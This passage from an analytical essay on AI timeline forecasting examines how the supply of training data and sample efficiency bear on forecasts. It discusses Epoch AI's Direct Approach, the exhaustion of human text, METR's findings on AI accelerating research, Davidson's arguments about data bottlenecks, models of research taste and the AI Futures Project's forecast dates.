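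Astral Codex Ten also argues that the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the extreme anchors cancelled out. But going from an hour to a year multiplies the compute requirement by almost 9,000, which is seven years of progress at the growth rate Cotra expected. A deeper problem is that the horizon term assumes learning a day-long task takes day-long samples. Language models learn mostly from single tokens and then from rollouts, and they appear to manage long tasks partly by chaining short steps they have already learned. To the extent that this works, the formula overstates how much the training compute grows with task length.

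### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that based its requirement on text instead of the brain. Its reasoning, called the Direct Approach, is that if nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model could do much of a scientist's work. The reducible loss is roughly how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's text from a person's, so the judge has to read more to be sure when the reducible loss is smaller.

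For a worked case, take a paper of 5,600 tokens, which is Epoch AI's figure for a typical one, and a judge who wants to be 99 per cent sure. An ideal judge needs total evidence of ln 99, or 4.6. Epoch AI's median guess, from a poll of its own staff, is that human judges need 53 times as much text as an ideal one. The model therefore passes if its reducible loss is below

53 × 4.6 / 5,600 ≈ 0.044.

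The Chinchilla law then gives the training data that a compute-optimal model needs to get there. This is about 1.3 quadrillion tokens with the exponents that Epoch AI used, and about 44 trillion with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. The largest current models already train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the threshold is within today's range under the refit but well beyond it under Epoch AI's exponents. The fitted loss floors also differ by 0.13, which is three times the method's target loss. Quadrupling the length of the text multiplies the data needed by 141 with Epoch AI's exponent and by 44 with the refit, and Epoch AI's range for the length ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

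Epoch AI called these inputs illustrative and highly speculative, and treated the result as a soft upper bound, since someone might find a method that needs less compute than imitating people. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI, meaning a change comparable to the industrial revolution, by 2025, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. No such change has happened as of December 2026, but the median is still three years away and now looks much more plausible than a date in the 2050s. The model reached this median using a faster rate of algorithmic progress, about 2.5-fold a year before adjustments, taken from computer vision. Its four components do not include the supply of text.

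### When human text runs out

The estimate most people use comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who in 2024 put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. An August 2026 article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了*, still gives the same window and adds that high-quality text could run out as early as 2026.

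Because demand for training text multiplies each year, even an uncertain estimate of the stock gives a fairly narrow range of dates for when it will run out. Suppose a developer trains on 30 trillion different tokens in 2026 and wants 2.5 times as many each year. A stock of 100 trillion lasts 1.3 years, 300 trillion lasts 2.5, and 1,000 trillion lasts 3.8. Training on the text four times, which works almost as well as using fresh text, adds another year and a half. A strict filter shortens the time. If only 13 per cent of the 300 trillion tokens passes, as with the RefinedWeb filter on raw web pages, the developer runs short within four months.

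"Running out" therefore means that the part of n that is cheap to obtain stops growing, at a date that depends on how selective the developer is. Progress did not visibly slow when the window began. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years before, whatever the reason.

Some kinds of text run short much earlier. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the share of tokens is similar, the stock of Chinese text is about 4 trillion tokens, although a model can apply much of what it learns in English to Chinese.

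The supply of new material can also shrink. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on the website Stack Overflow. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, that fell below 50,000 because people asked a chatbot instead, 爱范儿 reports. The old answers are still there, but fewer people are writing down how to use whatever came out last year. This hardly changes the total number of tokens, but it matters for how well the data covers new technology, and for whether AI systems can keep up with their own inventions.

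### Can inefficient learners do AI research?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh argued that poor sample efficiency need not stop AI from doing common office work, because companies can train a model on the common tasks in advance. But he said that some jobs, including software engineering, involve problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. He was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. He said the companies' plan for such jobs was to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem. He left open whether inefficient learners could do that research.

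By November, Patel had changed his view, partly because of progress in fields with checkable answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still holds that current models' weak learning limits their usefulness, and that GPT-6 will not automate all office work.

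The two positions are compatible if AI research is unusual among novel work. A laboratory can run an experiment, measure the loss and feed the result back, so it can use computation to get more samples when it learns little from each one. A hospital with 50 cases of a new procedure can't use computation to get more cases.

Dwarkesh also cites a METR investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports the main figures in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Since October 2025, a combined test score for Anthropic's internal models has risen about 29 points a year instead of 15, or 1.9 times as fast, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed, but stresses how uncertain this is.

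In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He thinks computing power for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic ran more experiments, which is growth in n, and its models need not have learned more from each one. He also points out that METR investigated only AI research. People who expect slow progress often argue that a shortage of data will limit progress in other fields, and METR did not test that claim.

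### Davidson's case that shortages slow progress without stopping it

Davidson's article for Forethought is the fullest attempt to work out where data would limit AI progress. It considers a software-driven acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips grows slowly. Davidson argues that the amount of data is no obstacle to this, because better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can use one dataset for any number of experiments. In terms of the product rule, efficiency (e) rises while the number of samples (n) stays fixed.

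This is sound but incomplete, because past gains in "software" came partly from better text. In Dwarkesh and Han's experiment, newer recipes alone gave a 3.7-fold gain over six years, and adding newer data raised it to about 15-fold. If that split held for large models and the data stopped improving, the same progress would take about twice as long. Davidson would be surprised by a slowdown greater than this crude estimate. He agrees that better data may account for much of the measured progress, and two of his bottlenecks follow from that.

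#### New techniques that nobody has written about

Current models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such body of writing will exist. A handful of AI-written papers won't be enough, because models learn too little from each document. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on techniques that AI invents. Davidson calls the burden of fixing this a "paradigm tax". Developers can fix it by generating many varied examples or by improving how models learn.

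Measurements of synthetic data suggest that models have more difficulty learning new ideas that few people have written about. When Kim and colleagues added 32 rephrased versions of every document, the gain was equivalent to having only 1.48 times as much original text. Rewording one description is a poor substitute for hundreds of people using an idea for different purposes. However, GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, so a model can learn some new rules without a corpus. Those games are tiny compared with a new way of training neural networks, and nobody has measured how much the lack of text hinders learning ideas of that kind.

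#### Data better than any person could make

So far, developers have been improving their training data towards Davidson's human-quality ceiling, the best data they can readily get from people. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. To get data beyond that ceiling, AI systems would have to make their own examples, by thinking for longer or by practising on hard tasks with checkable answers.

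Davidson thinks harder data work can't stop an acceleration because it slows every stage by about the same proportion. For example, three successive improvements that would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months if harder data work made each take 50 per cent longer, so progress would still speed up.

The argument holds only if the handicap stays roughly constant, or at least grows more slowly than the steps shrink. If it doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8, the three steps take 24 months each and there is no acceleration. This could plausibly happen, because good data above human level depend on checking, and in fields without automatic checks, checking may get harder the further a system moves beyond people. Davidson replies that it is easier to set a hard problem and verify the answer than to solve it. That is true of mathematics and programming, but less clearly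 true of deciding which research direction will produce useful results in three years. He also notes that data in many areas are already close to the ceiling. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

Davidson is more concerned that some algorithmic gains appear only with more compute and data. He thinks this could well prevent an acceleration if progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant. He classes this as a shortage of compute, but for a forecaster who multiplies samples (n) by efficiency (e), it is another reason e might stop growing when n does.

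#### Learning algorithms that transfer

After such an acceleration, AI systems would still lack data on most jobs. Davidson argues that by then they will have learning methods as efficient as people's, developed on digital tasks, and that these methods will work elsewhere. AlphaZero's method can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer was first used for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people can use it to learn string theory. Unlike evolution, developers can also test for transfer as they go, by working out a method on one set of digital tasks and trying it on very different ones.

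The examples support the claim that a good method keeps working in a new field, but they don't show that it stays as efficient. In Volkova and colleagues' tests, the optimizer Muon saved much less data in one language-modelling setting than in another. The networks with built-in symmetry learned molecular forces from far fewer examples because their design suited molecules. People also forget the many methods that didn't spread.

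The forecast for the wider economy depends on how much more experience AI needs than a person to learn a job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months. That is several careers for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but only about a day on the job for one that needs 100,000 times as much experience. Firms may also refuse to hand over their records, since these often set them apart from competitors. Davidson expects exclusive deals, in which the resulting AI works only for the firm that supplied the data, and thinks AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year. These deals would keep each firm's records separate, however, so every system would have less to learn from.

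### Research judgement as something learned

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose informative experiments. Oliver Sourbut thinks taste is specific to a field and comes from experience of experiments, either firsthand or through textbooks and conversations. An AI system can improve its taste by seeing many more experiments or by learning more from each. It can also try to make up for weak taste by thinking for longer, but Sourbut expects sharply diminishing returns until new results come in. Giving a model every laboratory log and expert interview would produce a one-time improvement, because taste becomes outdated as a field advances.

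This can be written as a small model. Let a laboratory run n experiments a month, let each add e to its stock of taste, and let a fraction δ of the stock go stale every month. The stock settles where gains equal losses, at

taste = n × e / δ.

With n = 100 experiments a month, e = 1 and a share δ = 5 per cent of taste going stale each month, taste settles at n × e / δ = 2,000. If AI doubles the number of experiments and the field moves twice as fast as a result, δ doubles too and taste stays at 2,000. Taste would then rise only if researchers learned more from each experiment, raising e. In practice δ might grow more slowly than n, because the general principles of good experiments don't go stale. Still, a forecaster who assumes that ten times the experiments means ten times the taste is ignoring how the extra experiments speed up the field.

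### How the AI Futures Project handles it

Like Cotra's model, the AI Futures Project's main model compares effective compute with a requirement, but it takes the requirement from trends in what AI can already do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the model first used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. Because nobody knows which horizon would be enough, they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. This approach doesn't estimate sample complexity explicitly, but leaves it implicit in the assumption that the trend will continue.

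The model measures research taste by where a researcher would rank among human researchers. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that in this model, AI taste rises by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. A year of such progress is enough to go from an average researcher to about the best in 740. The rate is set by progress in general, not by the number of experiments a system needs to acquire such judgement.

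METR's findings led the project to bring its dates forward sharply in November. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a speed-up from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used this figure and several simpler trends to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, defined roughly as the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human ones and no AI.

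| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extrapolated in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

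The dates agree more closely than the evidence warrants, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company over roughly the same year. The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulations that match a speed-up of this size by November. Three months before, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4 per cent chance, so the date relies on the far tail of a model that had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

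ronbodkin shows how much depends on the assumption about taste. He divides it into two parts. One is the ability to choose small experiments whose gains survive at full scale, which a laboratory can check. The other is the ability to choose measurements that reflect what anyone really wants from a model, which is slow and difficult to check. If both improve by 3 standard deviations a year, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027. If the second part improves by only 0.5, it arrives in February 2029. Neither rate comes from counting experiments, and the 0.5 is an assumption, so this is a test of sensitivity and not a rival forecast.

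#### A first measurement of taste

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures models' taste in designing experiments. Each model designs a series of experiments, and a separate, fixed coding agent runs them, so the model's programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as having twice the taste. This is effectively a sample-efficiency ratio, measured in experimental compute. Across eight research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models, at 2.3 times the expert baseline, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by at least two experts.

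On this scale, the leading models' taste has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But Sherburn finds no change of pace in the models' final scores. Both results can be right, because converting a score into compute depends on the slope of the curve. Where doubling compute adds one point, a one-point lead is equivalent to twice the compute. Higher up the curve, where doubling compute adds only a quarter of a point, the same lead is equivalent to 16 times the compute. A forecaster who puts the 3-month doubling into a model will therefore predict explosive growth in research ability, while one who uses final scores will predict steady growth.

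The benchmark also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the choice of what to work on. Even so, the result is some evidence against the expectation that AI would trail experts in experimental judgement for years. It doesn't contradict Sourbut, since the models may have learned that judgement from a vast number of practice experiments.

### Signs of a real jump in sample efficiency

Rising test scores would not reveal a jump in data efficiency, since more data, more compute or a stronger teacher model can also raise them. Total spending on data would not reveal one either, because companies might well buy more examples if each became more valuable. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the industry that supplies training data at about $10 billion and suggests it could reach $100 billion in a few years. The hours of expert work per practice task could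 also fall without any improvement in learning, because AI agents are beginning to help build these tasks.

The number of examples a model needs to learn a new skill would be more informative. A laboratory could invent a programming language or training technique after a model's training cutoff, write a short manual, and record how many worked examples the model needs before it performs as well as it does with an established equivalent. This would measure the paradigm tax, and repeating the test with each new model would show whether the tax is shrinking. The examples would have to stay secret so that later models are not trained on them.

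Learning curves on a fixed body of text would reveal a jump in the data efficiency of pretraining. Contests such as NanoGPT Slowrun already hold the text constant, but they use only 100 million tokens, and most of the gains come from extra computation. One warning sign would be a large gain with only a few passes over the text and no outside teacher model, especially if the gain grew with the dataset, because the learning curve would then be steeper as well as lower. Another would be a BabyLM model that could learn reliably from examples in its prompt, since models have so far needed billions of tokens to develop that ability.

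For the largest models, outsiders depend on what companies publish. If OpenAI and Anthropic reported the number of unique tokens, the number of passes over them and the training compute alongside each loss, anyone could see whether the loss had fallen because the model was trained on more samples. They would also need to report how much of the text other models had generated. Otherwise, an increase in knowledge taken from those models would look like better learning.
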